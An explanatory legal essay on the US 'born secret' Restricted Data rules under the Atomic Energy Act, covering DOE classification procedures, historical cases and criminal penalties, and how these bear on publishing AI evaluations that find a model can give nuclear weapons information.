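# Born-secret nuclear information and the publication of AI safety findings

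## What Restricted Data is and how it differs from other classified information

Restricted Data is the legal category in the United States for information about nuclear weapons and the materials that fuel them. Congress created it in 1946. Unlike other American official secrets, a fact in this category is, on the usual reading of the statute, classified from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never dealt with the government. Such information is called "born secret" or "born classified".

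For decades the rule mattered mainly to physicists, weapons laboratories and the occasional journalist, but it now also matters to people who test AI systems. Suppose a researcher at a company or a university finds that an AI model can give accurate information about how nuclear weapons work, and she wants to know whether she may publish the finding. With most military subjects, she would first ask whether an official had classified anything. With nuclear weapons, she has to start with the subject matter, because Restricted Data may cover her finding even if no official has heard of it.

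Her finding could take several forms. Many come from an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do. In red-teaming, one type of evaluation, experts try to draw out harmful behaviour by any means they can think of, producing transcripts of the model's output. Some evaluations measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's performance compared with working without it. Another form is a probe, a small statistical model trained on the larger model's internal activity to detect whether certain knowledge is represented there. The last is the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. If the developer lets anyone download them, the model is open-weight, and the release cannot be undone.

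The Department of Energy (DOE) sets out its rules for running the classification system in part 1045 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The rules define "information" as facts, data or knowledge, as opposed to the medium that holds them. The medium is called "matter", which includes electronic data in any form. A file should therefore be judged by the facts someone could get from it. For example, a test score of 60% and a transcript full of technical answers contain different amounts of nuclear information.

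### The three limbs of the definition

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as "all data" on any of three subjects, except data that officials have declassified or moved to another category. The wording has been stable. CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* (1982) gives the definition in nearly the same words as today's regulation.

The first subject is the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". A related statute, which OpenJurist reproduces as *50 USC 47f*, defines an atomic weapon as a device using atomic energy whose principal purpose is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. The definition excludes a missile that carries the device and can be separated from it. According to the copy of the statutory definitions on CustomsMobile, "design" covers both drawings and the research and development data behind them. Within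 this subject, DOE presumes that the date and place of a past US nuclear test are unclassified, along with its yield if given as a broad range such as "less than 20 kilotons". It presumes that detailed designs of nuclear explosives are classified, including those of weapons retired long ago.

The second part of the definition covers the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium, though the Act lets officials add other materials. A general, textbook-level description of how a production process works is harmless, as is a list of the types of waste that the weapons plants generate. Details of the critical steps or components are presumed to be Restricted Data.

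The third limb, the use of special nuclear material to produce energy, does not mention weapons and covers what happens in any nuclear power station. An explanation of how a civilian reactor turns the heat of its fuel into electricity therefore falls within the subject, but DOE presumes it unclassified. Most of what remains classified is military, such as features of naval propulsion reactors that civilian reactors neither share nor need.

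These presumptions, which DOE lists in the Code of Federal Regulations, do not settle every case, but they show how the definition works in practice. Each of the harmless examples falls within the wording of one part of the definition, so the wording alone would not have made it safe to print. Information becomes publishable through the exception, as officials decide to declassify it, which they have been doing since 1946. DOE's compilation of those decisions had reached 169 pages by 2002. The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* recounts that the department marked the compilation "Official Use Only" that year and released it only after a freedom-of-information request.

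### Why "all data" leads to "born secret"

The born-secret reading follows from the definition of Restricted Data, which covers "all data" concerning the three subjects except what officials have declassified or moved elsewhere. A new fact about those subjects is usually Restricted Data from the moment somebody works it out, because no official has had occasion to exclude it. The only exception is a fact in a subject area that officials have already declassified. Even then, DOE may consider whether new information in that area warrants classification, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature.

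The definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of who produced the data, where, or who funded the work. *AI “Born Secret”?*, a post on the Act and AI by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, lists possible authors ranging from a government laboratory to a Princeton undergraduate. Arvin Quist points out in his history of the system, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, that a person could therefore originate Restricted Data and lack the clearance to possess it. According to Quist, the system rests on the assumption that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that it has to be controlled immediately.

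Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data does not automatically declassify it, although a sufficiently credible disclosure will prompt DOE to consider doing so. This matters for AI because developers train language models largely on public text. If a model learned a fact from the open web, that is decent evidence that the fact is public, but weaker evidence that it is declassified.

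Restricted Data is less absolutely "born secret" than the phrase suggests. Quist writes that the government has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data, only the power to declassify it, but he concedes in a footnote that this is "not strictly true", because DOE decides what falls within the definition. He also describes an exception, under DOE procedures that he traces to 1967 and 1972, that let research on some newer methods of separating isotopes stay unclassified until it showed a reasonable potential for producing practical quantities of material.

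The current regulation softens the rule further. New information that fits the definition is presumed classified until DOE's Director of the Office of Classification makes an initial determination, and the director may classify it only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The Secretary of Energy or the deputy must decide in writing whether to classify information produced privately. The courts have never settled whether the government may enforce the born-secret reading against a private publisher, because the only case to raise the question, in 1979, ended before an appeals court could rule. The phrase "born secret" is not in the definition, and is best read as a longstanding DOE interpretation that the department applies with some discretion.

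### The contrast with national security information

Most other US classified information is national security information, which officials classify under an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526. Zhang and Henderson describe this information as "born in the open", because it becomes secret only when an official with classification authority decides to classify it. The order, as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, requires each delegation of that authority to be in writing and to identify the official by name or position.

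| | Restricted Data | National security information |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | A statute, the Atomic Energy Act | An executive order, which a president can replace |
| When secrecy begins | At creation, on the born-secret reading | When an authorised official classifies the information |
| Whose information it can be | Anyone's, including a private person's | The government's |
| When secrecy ends | Only when officials declassify it | When officials declassify it, or automatically on a set date or event |

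The two systems use the same three levels (Top Secret, Secret and Confidential), which causes some confusion. Restricted Data is a category of information rather than a level of sensitivity, so a document can be Secret and contain Restricted Data. The name is also unrelated to the old grade "Restricted", which the Manhattan Project's 1945 security manual applied to relatively unimportant administrative and technical matters.

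The two categories also differ in where human judgement enters. With national security information, an official has to weigh the harm of disclosure twice, once to classify and once to declassify. Quist observes that Restricted Data in theory requires only the second judgement, because Congress made the first in advance for the whole subject. This matters in practice for the researcher with the AI model. If she independently works out something about radar, she has not thereby created national security information, but she cannot rely on the same reasoning if she works out something about a nuclear weapon.

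The Atomic Energy Act never describes Restricted Data as "classified". Quist infers that it is classified because the Act prescribes strict controls and then provides for declassification. Congress also separates the two terms in a definitions section of the U.S. Code covering the weapons plants, tying "classified information" to executive orders and giving "Restricted Data" its own entry.

### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

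Scientists began withholding nuclear results before the law required it. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, a physicist then at Columbia University, started asking colleagues not to publish their work on fission. The first attempts failed, partly because the leading French group did not cooperate. By June 1940 Gregory Breit, a member of the National Academy of Sciences, had a committee reviewing fission papers before journals printed them. Sensitive papers went only to a limited group of researchers, with the promise that they would eventually be published under their original dates to preserve their authors' claim to priority. According to Quist, the government neither urged this nor took part.

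The wartime Manhattan Project then brought almost all American work on the subject inside one secret organisation. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that all atomic-energy information there was, in practice, born classified. Hardly anyone thought about principles for releasing it until the war was nearly over.

Congress considered a narrower rule for peacetime. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 tried to separate "basic scientific information", which would circulate freely, from "related technical information", which the government would control. The line was hard to draw. One witness told the Senate committee that in his experience basic science and practical know-how ran into each other "in indescribable confusion". In early 1946, news broke of Soviet espionage aimed at atomic secrets in the United States and Canada, when legislators already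 doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough. The final Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, dropped the distinction and covered "all data".

At the time, the born-secret rule affected few private people. The government controlled the field from the mining of ore to the finished weapon and owned essentially all the fissionable material in the country, so outsiders could produce little nuclear information. But companies wanted to build power reactors, and in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other nations. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened the industry to private firms but kept the born-secret rule. The rule is awkward today because it arose under a government monopoly that no longer exists.

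The 1954 Act made release easier. Under the 1946 Act, the authorities could release information only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security. The 1954 Act allowed release if publication posed no "undue risk", which leaves more room for judgement. It also provided for declassifying whole subject areas and required a continuous review of what else could be declassified. Congress also added the word "design" to the definition of Restricted Data and replaced "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material", chiefly so that the term could cover fusion fuels.

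The 1954 Act also created a category that officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. It covers information that DOE and the Department of Defense have jointly removed from Restricted Data because it relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons. Despite the name, this information is still classified, and agencies protect it much as they protect national security information. A parallel category covers intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes, and the current version of section 142 of the Act allows officials to return such information to Restricted Data.

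### Who runs the system

The 1946 Act gave control to the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body that took over from the Army. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. Its weapons work passed to a short-lived successor agency and then, in 1977, to the newly founded DOE, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of civilian plants. "The Commission" in older documents about Restricted Data can therefore usually be read as DOE. The Department of Energy (2018) described its authority over Restricted Data as government-wide in the preamble to its rewritten classification rule, so other agencies that hold such information follow DOE's rules.

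The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) runs the department's weapons programme, but other officials make the main classification decisions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Director of the Office of Classification decides whether nuclear-related information is Restricted Data, and the Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides whether to declassify it. Below them, trained people called derivative classifiers apply written classification guides to individual documents. If no guide covers a point, they refer it to the Office of Classification.

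These procedures may prove less permanent than the statute. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a direct final rule of 29 May, attached expiry dates to a long list of regulations, including part 1045. The rule was due to take effect on 13 July unless significant adverse comments arrived first. The Code of Federal Regulations recorded a change to part 1045 at about that date, which suggests, but does not prove, that the rule took effect. The rule lets DOE extend a regulation any number of times, for up to five years at a time, but a regulation lapses if DOE does not extend it. If part 1045 lapsed, the definition of Restricted Data would stand because it is in the Act. The presumptions about what is open, and the requirement that the Secretary or the deputy decide personally on private information, are in the regulation and would lapse with it.

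## How information produced outside government is judged to be Restricted Data

Part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains tests for deciding whether new information is Restricted Data. DOE wrote them mainly for its own officials and contractors. A researcher outside government can read the tests and roughly guess whether her own finding qualifies, but she cannot use several of the procedures.

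As written, the classification rules in Title 10, part 1045 of the Code of Federal Regulations apply to people who have access to Restricted Data and to any person who generates information with "the potential to be" Restricted Data. A "person" can be an individual, a company or a private institution such as a university.

DOE seems to have had a much smaller group in mind. In the preamble to its 2018 revision of the rules, it said that very few private entities have access to Restricted Data, and gave access permit holders and firms working on isotope separation as examples. DOE's *Information Classification* (1997), which proposed the previous version of the rules, assumed that outside organisations would produce Restricted Data documents only under government contracts. The procedures therefore suit a contractor with a security office better than a laboratory that comes across nuclear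 information while testing software.

### The tests for new information

Ordinarily, the Director of the Office of Classification applies the "undue risk" test to new information that fits the statutory definition. Before deciding, the director considers a list of prohibitions, a list of presumptions and seven criteria.

The prohibitions mostly concern motive. Officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to spare a person or agency embarrassment, or to restrain competition. They also may not use classification to delay releasing information "bearing solely on" the physical environment or on public or worker health and safety. This last rule probably doesn't help AI safety research. The Department of Energy explained it in 1997 as part of its commitment to release environmental and health information, including information about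 human radiation experiments, and a finding that a model gives out weapons information bears on public safety but hardly "solely" on it.

For each subject, the director starts from the presumptions in the Code of Federal Regulations. DOE presumes that basic science, from mathematics to medicine, is unclassified, along with the general effects of nuclear weapons and most physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure. It presumes that the vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage are Restricted Data, as are the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion if those properties are useful mainly for weapons work.

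A model's answer to a general physics question would be presumed unclassified and a detailed answer about a weapon presumed classified, but the director could depart from either presumption. Under the 1997 proposal, officials who did so had to be able to give the public a reason. DOE dropped the requirement for a separate justification in 2018. It also dropped an annual report on the system, for which it had received only one request in two decades.

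The director then considers seven criteria. One is whether the information is already so widely known, or so apparent to knowledgeable observers, that classifying it would damage the credibility of the system. Four concern harm:

- whether publication would help others counter US weapons or otherwise jeopardise them
- whether it would significantly help an adversary to acquire or improve nuclear weapons
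- whether it would help terrorists, a criterion that DOE added in 2018
- whether it would damage foreign relations.

The director's remaining two considerations are whether publication would serve the public welfare, including public discussion and education, and whether it would help government programmes run more cheaply or gain more public acceptance.

DOE gives no weights for these criteria, so a researcher cannot calculate an answer. But under the rules, the director cannot classify information if there is "significant doubt about the need to classify" it.

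An AI safety finding could do reasonably well under these criteria. If it consists of facts from textbooks and well-known websites, the criterion about widely known information favours publication. DOE also has reason to consider the value of warning people about a model under the public-welfare criterion. The case for publication is weaker if the model has worked out something new, or has combined scattered facts in a way that would save a weapons programme time.

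If the director classifies the information, its level depends on the damage disclosure could cause. Top Secret requires "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret requires "serious damage". Confidential requires only undue risk to the common defense and security, which is also the threshold for classifying the information at all. Most Restricted Data is Secret. In the 1997 proposal, DOE's example of Top Secret information was a comprehensive description of a nuclear explosive design, and its example of Secret information was the design of a single component. DOE later removed the examples as unnecessary, but they suggest that more complete information is classified at a higher level.

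### Classification guides, association and compilation

Derivative classifiers, rather than the director, review most documents, using classification guides that list exactly which facts about a project or programme are classified. DOE reviews its guides on Restricted Data at least once every five years and declassifies any information in them that no longer meets the standard.

The researcher cannot look up her own finding in the classification guides in the same way, because Subpart B of *Management of Restricted Data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires agencies to limit even unclassified ones to people with a need to know.

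This is a serious handicap, because the public presumptions are too coarse to settle a borderline case. In 1997, the Department of Energy listed five areas of nuclear technology that still contained classified information:

- the design and use of nuclear weapons
- the production of weapons and nuclear material
- inertial confinement fusion, which compresses small targets of fusion fuel, for example with lasers
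- military reactors
- isotope separation.

Each area contained both classified and declassified facts, and DOE wrote that telling them apart required technical expertise and a guide. An outsider can therefore work out that her finding is in a risky area, but often cannot tell whether the finding itself is classified.

When an agency sends the director a document that no guide covers, the director has 30 days to check whether existing guidance covers the information. If it does not, the director must make an initial determination and report the result within 90 days of receiving the document. In the meantime, the agency must protect the document as at least Secret. DOE raised this minimum from Confidential in 2018, on the grounds that most Restricted Data is Secret.

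The Code of Federal Regulations also gives officials two ways to classify a document in which every fact is unclassified.

Classification by association applies when two or more unclassified facts, combined in a specific way, produce a classified statement. Suppose one public document names a factory that supplies a weapons programme, and another lists the factory's products. Each may be harmless on its own, but a reader with both might learn something classified about the weapon. A derivative classifier may classify a document on this basis.

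Classification by compilation applies to a large number of often similar pieces of information. The collection merits classification if its "selection, arrangement, or completeness" adds enough value, even if no particular pair of facts in it reveals a secret. A derivative classifier may make this decision only if a guide covers the compilation. Otherwise, the decision goes to the director. Officials never mark individual portions of such a document as classified or unclassified, which makes sense because the collection as a whole is sensitive.

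Under the compilation rule, a collection of a few hundred correct answers from a model, sorted by topic and checked by an expert, might be more sensitive than any single answer. The rule also weakens the argument that a collection must be safe because each item came from the public internet.

### Which procedures a private researcher can use

An outsider can write to DOE under several of its procedures, but only some of them could lead to a decision about her own work. The table lists the procedures in part 1045 closest to her situation.

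| Procedure | Who can use it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Question or comment about classification policy | Anyone | DOE tries to reply within 60 days |
| Review before public release | Anyone who generates or holds material that may contain Restricted Data | DOE reviews the material, with no deadline in the provision |
| Declassification proposal | Anyone | DOE considers it, with no deadline in the provision |
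| Request for a review of a government document | Anyone, with some exceptions for weapons design documents | DOE reviews the document and the requester can appeal |
| Formal challenge to a classification | People with access to Restricted Data | A reply within 60 days and two levels of appeal |
| Initial determination where no guide applies | Agencies and their contractors | A decision within 90 days |

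The question-and-comment procedure is the easiest to use, and DOE promises that nobody will face retribution for asking. However, the procedure covers questions about DOE's policies and procedures, so it is better for learning how to submit a paper than whether the paper is safe to publish.

Review before public release comes closest to what the researcher needs. Read literally, the Code of Federal Regulations requires "any person" who generates or possesses material that might contain Restricted Data to have DOE review it before releasing it to the public. This includes material that draws on the open literature, because published sources may contain facts that are still classified. Until the review, the holder is supposed to mark the material as a working paper and protect it at the highest level that might apply, which few university departments could do.

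DOE probably did not mean to impose such a duty on everyone who writes about nuclear physics. In the preamble to the 2018 revision of the Code of Federal Regulations, the department said its changes would not significantly affect current practices. Its reason for rewording the review rules concerned people who already have access. The department explained that the old version relied on an "authorized holder" believing that information might be Restricted Data, and that such beliefs could be unreliable.

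The sanctions also suit insiders better. For violations other than misclassifying information, the regulation provides only for administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand, suspension or dismissal, which have little effect on someone who does not work for the government. The criminal penalties in the Atomic Energy Act are separate. Still, the regulation uses the words "any person", and a researcher who knowingly skipped the review could not count on DOE to read them narrowly.

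Anyone who thinks that information should not be classified can submit a declassification proposal. The proposal must be in writing and describe the information, and it may include reasons. People with access to Restricted Data must send their proposals by secure means. The regulation has no such requirement for outsiders, although their descriptions could be just as sensitive. An outsider would be sensible to describe the subject in general terms and ask DOE how to send the details.

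The researcher could also ask for a declassification review of a government document that contains the fact she wants to publish, either under the Freedom of Information Act or through a procedure called mandatory declassification review. A released document would be good evidence that the fact is open. She would learn less from a refusal, since agencies may decline to confirm or deny that a document exists if its existence is classified. If DOE refuses to release Restricted Data, she can appeal within the department, but not to the interagency panel that hears appeals about national security information.

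Formal challenges have firmer deadlines, but only people with access to Restricted Data can bring them. A challenger can expect a first response within 60 days. If no response comes within 180 days, or the response is unsatisfactory, the challenger can appeal to the Director of the Office of Classification and then to the Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security. If DOE classified a private researcher's own work, a weapons laboratory employee with access to Restricted Data could formally challenge the decision, but the researcher could not unless DOE first gave her access too.

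### The written determination for private information

The rule on privately generated information applies to whatever the government does not own, produce or control. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can decide whether to classify such information, and the decision must be in writing. If they classify it, DOE must announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal.

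DOE introduced the rule in 1997 as §1045.21 and moved it to §1045.90 in 2018. *No comment policy* (2013), an extract from that year's Code of Federal Regulations, contains the earlier wording, which differs slightly from today's.

| | §1045.21, adopted in 1997 | §1045.90, current text |
|---|---|---|
| What DOE may classify | "RD which is privately generated" | Privately generated "information", as Restricted Data |
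| Who decides | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, "personally and in writing" | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary, in writing |
| Delegation | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Public notice | A Federal Register notice consistent with national security and the private party's interests | The same, but the notice need not reveal any details |

DOE described the 2018 change as a rewording for clarity, and most of it is. DOE removed the word "personally", but the ban on delegation has much the same effect. The sentence on details matters more in practice. The old text already allowed a vague notice, because the notice had to protect national security, but the new text makes it explicit that DOE can announce a decision without revealing anything about the information, its author or the reasons. Other researchers might therefore learn that DOE had classified something without learning whether it resembled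 their own work.

The wording change in the first row of the table is small, but it bears on the central problem with the rule. Under the old wording, DOE could "classify RD", which suggested that the information was already Restricted Data before the Secretary classified it. Under the current wording, DOE classifies "information" as Restricted Data, which suggests that the decision is what makes it Restricted Data. DOE probably did not intend to change the law, since it called the revision a clarification. A regulation could not change the statutory definition in any case.

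The rule is a safeguard because it takes the decision away from the officials who run the classification system and gives it to two political appointees who must sign it. However, §1045.90 sets no deadline for a decision, gives the author no right to a hearing or an appeal, and does not require public notice when the Secretary decides not to classify something. An author who submits a paper and hears nothing cannot tell whether the Secretary has cleared it, is still considering it or has never seen it.

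The private-information rule may not apply if the researcher worked under an agreement with the federal government. Government information includes anything produced "by or for" the government, and DOE's definition of a contractor includes universities, grant recipients and licensees that have agreements with the federal government. If she tested the model under a government contract, the Director of the Office of Classification could use the ordinary process to decide whether her findings are Restricted Data. A grant is less clear, because the private-information rule mentions only contracts. Anyone relying on the rule would first need to check the funding and any testing agreement.

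### The status of private information before a determination

Born-secret information is Restricted Data from the moment someone works it out, so it is hard to see what the Secretary's written determination adds. If the determination is what makes a fact Restricted Data, the fact was not born secret.

The view that privately produced information is secret from the start has good support. The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data", and the Department of Energy (DOE) cannot narrow a statute by regulation. DOE conceded the point in 1997, when it wrote that its approach to new information "de-emphasizes, but does not abolish" the born-classified concept and that abolishing it would require amending the Act. DOE also traced its authority over privately produced information to the statutory definition. On that account, the power comes from the Act, and the regulation only limited who could use it.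 The current presumption that new information is secret is also consistent with this view.

Other parts of the rules suggest that an official has to decide whether private information is Restricted Data. DOE "may" classify such information, so it may also choose not to. Somebody has to judge whether release would cause undue risk. The Code of Federal Regulations also defines classified information as information "determined to be" Restricted Data or one of its related categories, which implies that someone has made that determination.

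The presumption of secrecy is a poor fit for private information. It lasts until the director decides, but the director has no power to classify private information. It is unclear from the text whether the presumption continues until the Secretary acts or never applies to private work.

The most plausible way to reconcile all this is to read the statute as giving the government a claim over the information from the start, which the determination turns into a specific decision. The government can argue before any determination that a fact falls within the definition, but once it has made one, it can point to a senior official's written finding of undue risk, a classification level and a public notice. An author who had been told of the determination would also struggle to argue that she did not know what she was publishing, which matters because the Act's main criminal penalties depend on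 a person's intent or beliefs.

The status of the researcher's finding therefore remains unresolved until the Secretary decides. She cannot treat the lack of a Federal Register notice as permission to publish. But the government would probably have a weaker case against her if neither of the two officials with authority over privately produced information had determined that her finding was Restricted Data.

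### The no-comment policy

An expert, such as a former weapons designer, could probably tell the researcher in a few minutes whether a model's answer was accurate and whether it was sensitive, without the formal procedures. The no-comment policy forbids this in many cases. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person with access to Restricted Data must not "confirm or expand upon" the classification status or technical accuracy of such information in the open literature. The rule also applies if the person only suspects that the information is Restricted Data.

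DOE reasons that a comment can do more damage than the original publication. Many claims about nuclear weapons appear online, some true and some false, and a reader without access to classified information cannot easily tell which are which. An expert who confirms a claim removes that uncertainty and shows an adversary where to look.

DOE has changed the wording over time. The 1997 proposal would have stopped cleared people from confirming, denying or expanding on public statements in the whole subject area. The version DOE adopted, which also appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), dropped "deny" and applied to classified information in the public domain. The 2018 revision added information suspected of being classified. Denials are still risky, because if experts denied every false claim, their silence about a claim would confirm it.

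This makes AI safety findings hard to verify. An evaluator needs to know whether a model's answers about weapons are correct, because accurate answers are more dangerous than confident wrong ones. The people best qualified to grade the answers are often barred from doing so publicly. An evaluator without access to Restricted Data can check the answers against published sources, but those sources may be wrong, and a cleared expert cannot point out an error if doing so would reveal the correct information.

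The policy concerns information already in the open literature, so DOE can still review a manuscript before publication, and the rules on public release expressly provide for this. But DOE's reply may be of limited use. If DOE told the author to remove three sentences, she would learn which ones it considered sensitive. DOE acknowledged in 1997 that its justifications for classification decisions might themselves contain Restricted Data, so an uncleared author might not be able to receive a full explanation. If the manuscript repeats material from the internet, officials also have to avoid confirming that the material is accurate.

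Asking DOE also carries a risk, because a question that describes the finding in detail alerts DOE to it and could lead to the written determination that the researcher hoped to avoid. A vague question is safer but will probably get a vague answer. These drawbacks don't justify publishing without asking, especially if the finding contains specific technical information, but the researcher should decide beforehand what she would do if DOE refused to comment or did not reply.

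### How the government has treated private nuclear work

Four episodes show how the government has handled nuclear information from outside its own programme. Three took place before the 1997 rule, so they are better evidence of official attitudes than of how the current procedure works.

The earliest case concerns the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. In 1960, the Atomic Energy Commission tightened secrecy around the technology, fearing that it would make enrichment easier for other countries. Several American companies worked on centrifuges during the 1960s with their own money, under the Commission's security controls. In 1967, the Commission went beyond restricting publication and ended this private research. The companies had no right to continue it, even though they had paid for it. The more lenient procedures that Quist traces to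 the same year suggest that the Commission objected less to methods that were still far from practical.

KMS Fusion, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wanted to generate energy by using lasers to compress pellets of fusion fuel. Its aim was civilian, but the physics overlapped with that of thermonuclear weapons. The Commission resisted at first. In 1971, the two reached a compromise that let KMS proceed with private money but kept the work subject to government classification controls. In May 1974, the company reported that its laser experiments had produced neutrons, a sign that fusion had taken place. It later came to depend on government contracts.

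KMS is an imperfect precedent for an independent researcher. Keith Brueckner, the physicist behind its approach, had consulted for the Commission and had access to classified work, so officials could suspect that his ideas drew on government secrets even though the company paid for the research. Someone who has never held a clearance would be in a stronger position. An AI company that employs former weapons laboratory scientists might face the same suspicion as KMS.

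John Aristotle Phillips is closer to the independent researcher. In 1976, as an undergraduate at Princeton, he used public sources to write a paper on the design of a crude atomic bomb. Freeman Dyson, the physicist who supervised him, gave the paper an A. A government weapons laboratory had already tested how far outsiders could get with public information, in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. But the story of a student who had designed a bomb fascinated the newspapers and spread quickly.

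Accounts of what happened next differ. In the popular version, the FBI confiscated the paper and the government classified it, but it is unclear whether any official formally did so. Checking the Federal Register would not settle the question, because the rule requiring a notice for private information came two decades later. The government did not prosecute Phillips, and he published a book about the episode in 1978. His case shows that a student's work could attract official attention, but it is weak evidence that the government could, or did, turn a student's paper into Restricted Data.

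The only publicly known use of the 1997 rule was on SILEX, a process for enriching uranium with lasers. An Australian company, Silex Systems, developed the process and licensed it to USEC, an American enrichment company that the government privatised in 1998. In June 2001, DOE announced in the Federal Register that it had classified some privately generated information about the process.

The project continued after the decision. USEC withdrew in 2003, but a venture led by General Electric later took over the American rights, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a commercial plant in 2012. Classification required the developers to work within the government's security system, which they would have had to deal with anyway to build an enrichment plant. The United States and Australia also already had an agreement to cooperate on the technology.

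SILEX shows that DOE will use its power to make a written determination on information from a private company. But the companies involved wanted to sell enriched uranium and had commercial reasons to keep the process secret. There is no public example of DOE using the 1997 rule against someone who wanted to publish a finding, as an AI researcher might.

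## What the Atomic Energy Act forbids and whom it can punish

The Secretary of Energy can classify a private researcher's finding but cannot punish her for publishing it. To punish her, the government must prove in federal court that she committed one of the crimes in the Atomic Energy Act. Each crime depends partly on what the person intended, knew or had reason to believe, so publishing Restricted Data is not enough by itself. One of the crimes applies mainly to people who have worked for the government or its contractors.

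### The four offences

The main offence is communicating Restricted Data, under section 2274 of title 42 of the U.S. Code (*Communication of Restricted Data*). Prosecutors must prove that a person had Restricted Data, lawfully or unlawfully, and communicated, transmitted or disclosed it to someone else, or attempted or conspired to do so. They must also prove either "intent to injure" or "reason to believe", two mental states that carry very different penalties. The offence applies to "whoever" commits it, a word that normally includes companies in federal statutes, so prosecutors could charge an AI developer as well as its employees.

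Section 2274 lists the forms that Restricted Data can take, including documents, photographs, models and appliances. In a 1954 statute, "model" presumably meant a physical model, but this makes little difference to how the section applies to AI, because the list ends with "information", which covers a chat transcript.

Section 2275 of the U.S. Code, *Receipt of Restricted Data*, forbids acquiring Restricted Data only if the person intends to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation. An evaluator who asks a model about weapons to find out whether it is safe therefore does not commit this offence, even if the answer turns out to be Restricted Data. Section 2274 governs whether she may then pass the answer on.

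Section 2276 forbids removing, concealing, altering or destroying material that contains Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It covers only material used to produce special nuclear material or in certain atomic energy research, such as federally funded research. It is unlikely to matter to a private AI researcher.

Section 2277 covers insiders who disclose Restricted Data to people not authorised to receive it. It applies even if the insider neither intends nor expects harm.

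| Section | Conduct | Mental state | Maximum penalty in the section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Communicating Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
| 2274(b) | Communicating Restricted Data | Reason to believe the data will be used in either way | 10 years in prison; $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Acquiring Restricted Data | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison; $100,000 fine |
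| 2276 | Removing, hiding, altering or destroying it | Intent, as in 2274(a) | Life in prison; $20,000 fine |
| 2277 | Disclosure by an insider, or a conspiracy to disclose or receive | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine; no prison |

Congress removed the death penalty in 1969. In 1999 it raised the maximum fine under section 2274(b) to $500,000, five times the fine for the more serious offence in section 2274(a). A year later it cut the section 2274(b) fine to $50,000, retroactively. A convicted person may still be fined more than the section states, because a general federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $250,000 for many felonies. The Justice Department gave $250,000 as the maximum fine when it announced a charge under section 2274(b) in 2007.

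Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276, so a researcher who publishes in October 2026 could be indicted as late as October 2036. The FBI investigates suspected crimes under the Act. Under the U.S. Code, only the Attorney General can start a case, and must advise DOE first. Until 1990, prosecuting the main offences also required the Attorney General's "express direction".

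### Court orders before publication

The government can act before anyone publishes. If DOE judges that a person has violated the Act or is about to, section 2280 in the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. DOE must make its case to the judge, who "may" grant an order but does not have to.

For a researcher with an unpublished paper, an injunction is probably a more immediate risk than prosecution because it can come quickly. In 1979, the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb. Judge Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March, one day after the government filed its case (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979).

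Section 2280 also covers violations of regulations and orders under the Act, which could include the rule on DOE review before public release. The government could argue that a researcher about to skip the review was about to violate a regulation, and that it therefore did not have to prove anything about her intentions. This argument appears to be untested, and a court might well doubt that DOE could impose such a duty on people who have never dealt with the department.

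James Goodale, a lawyer and executive at the New York Times, argued while the magazine's case was in court that section 2274 does not cover publishing at all. Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, compared the section with a similar provision of the Espionage Act, which the government had used against his newspaper in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. A federal judge had held that "communicate" in that provision did not include "publish", because Congress had used both words elsewhere in the same law. Goodale thought that the drafters of the Atomic Energy Act had probably copied the older statute. If so, he argued, the government could not use section 2280 to stop a publication either, because that section covers only acts that the rest of the Act forbids.

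An author would be unwise to rely on this. Section 2274 also uses the word "discloses", which naturally describes publication and does not appear in the Espionage Act provision. Goodale admitted that he had not researched the Act's legislative history. Judge Warren's restraining order covered "publishing or otherwise communicating", so he was treating publication as a form of communication.

### Intent to injure and reason to believe

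Under section 2274(a), prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Someone who sells reactor designs to a foreign government may care only about the money, but agrees to help the buyer in order to get it. A researcher who publishes a safety warning does not intend to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

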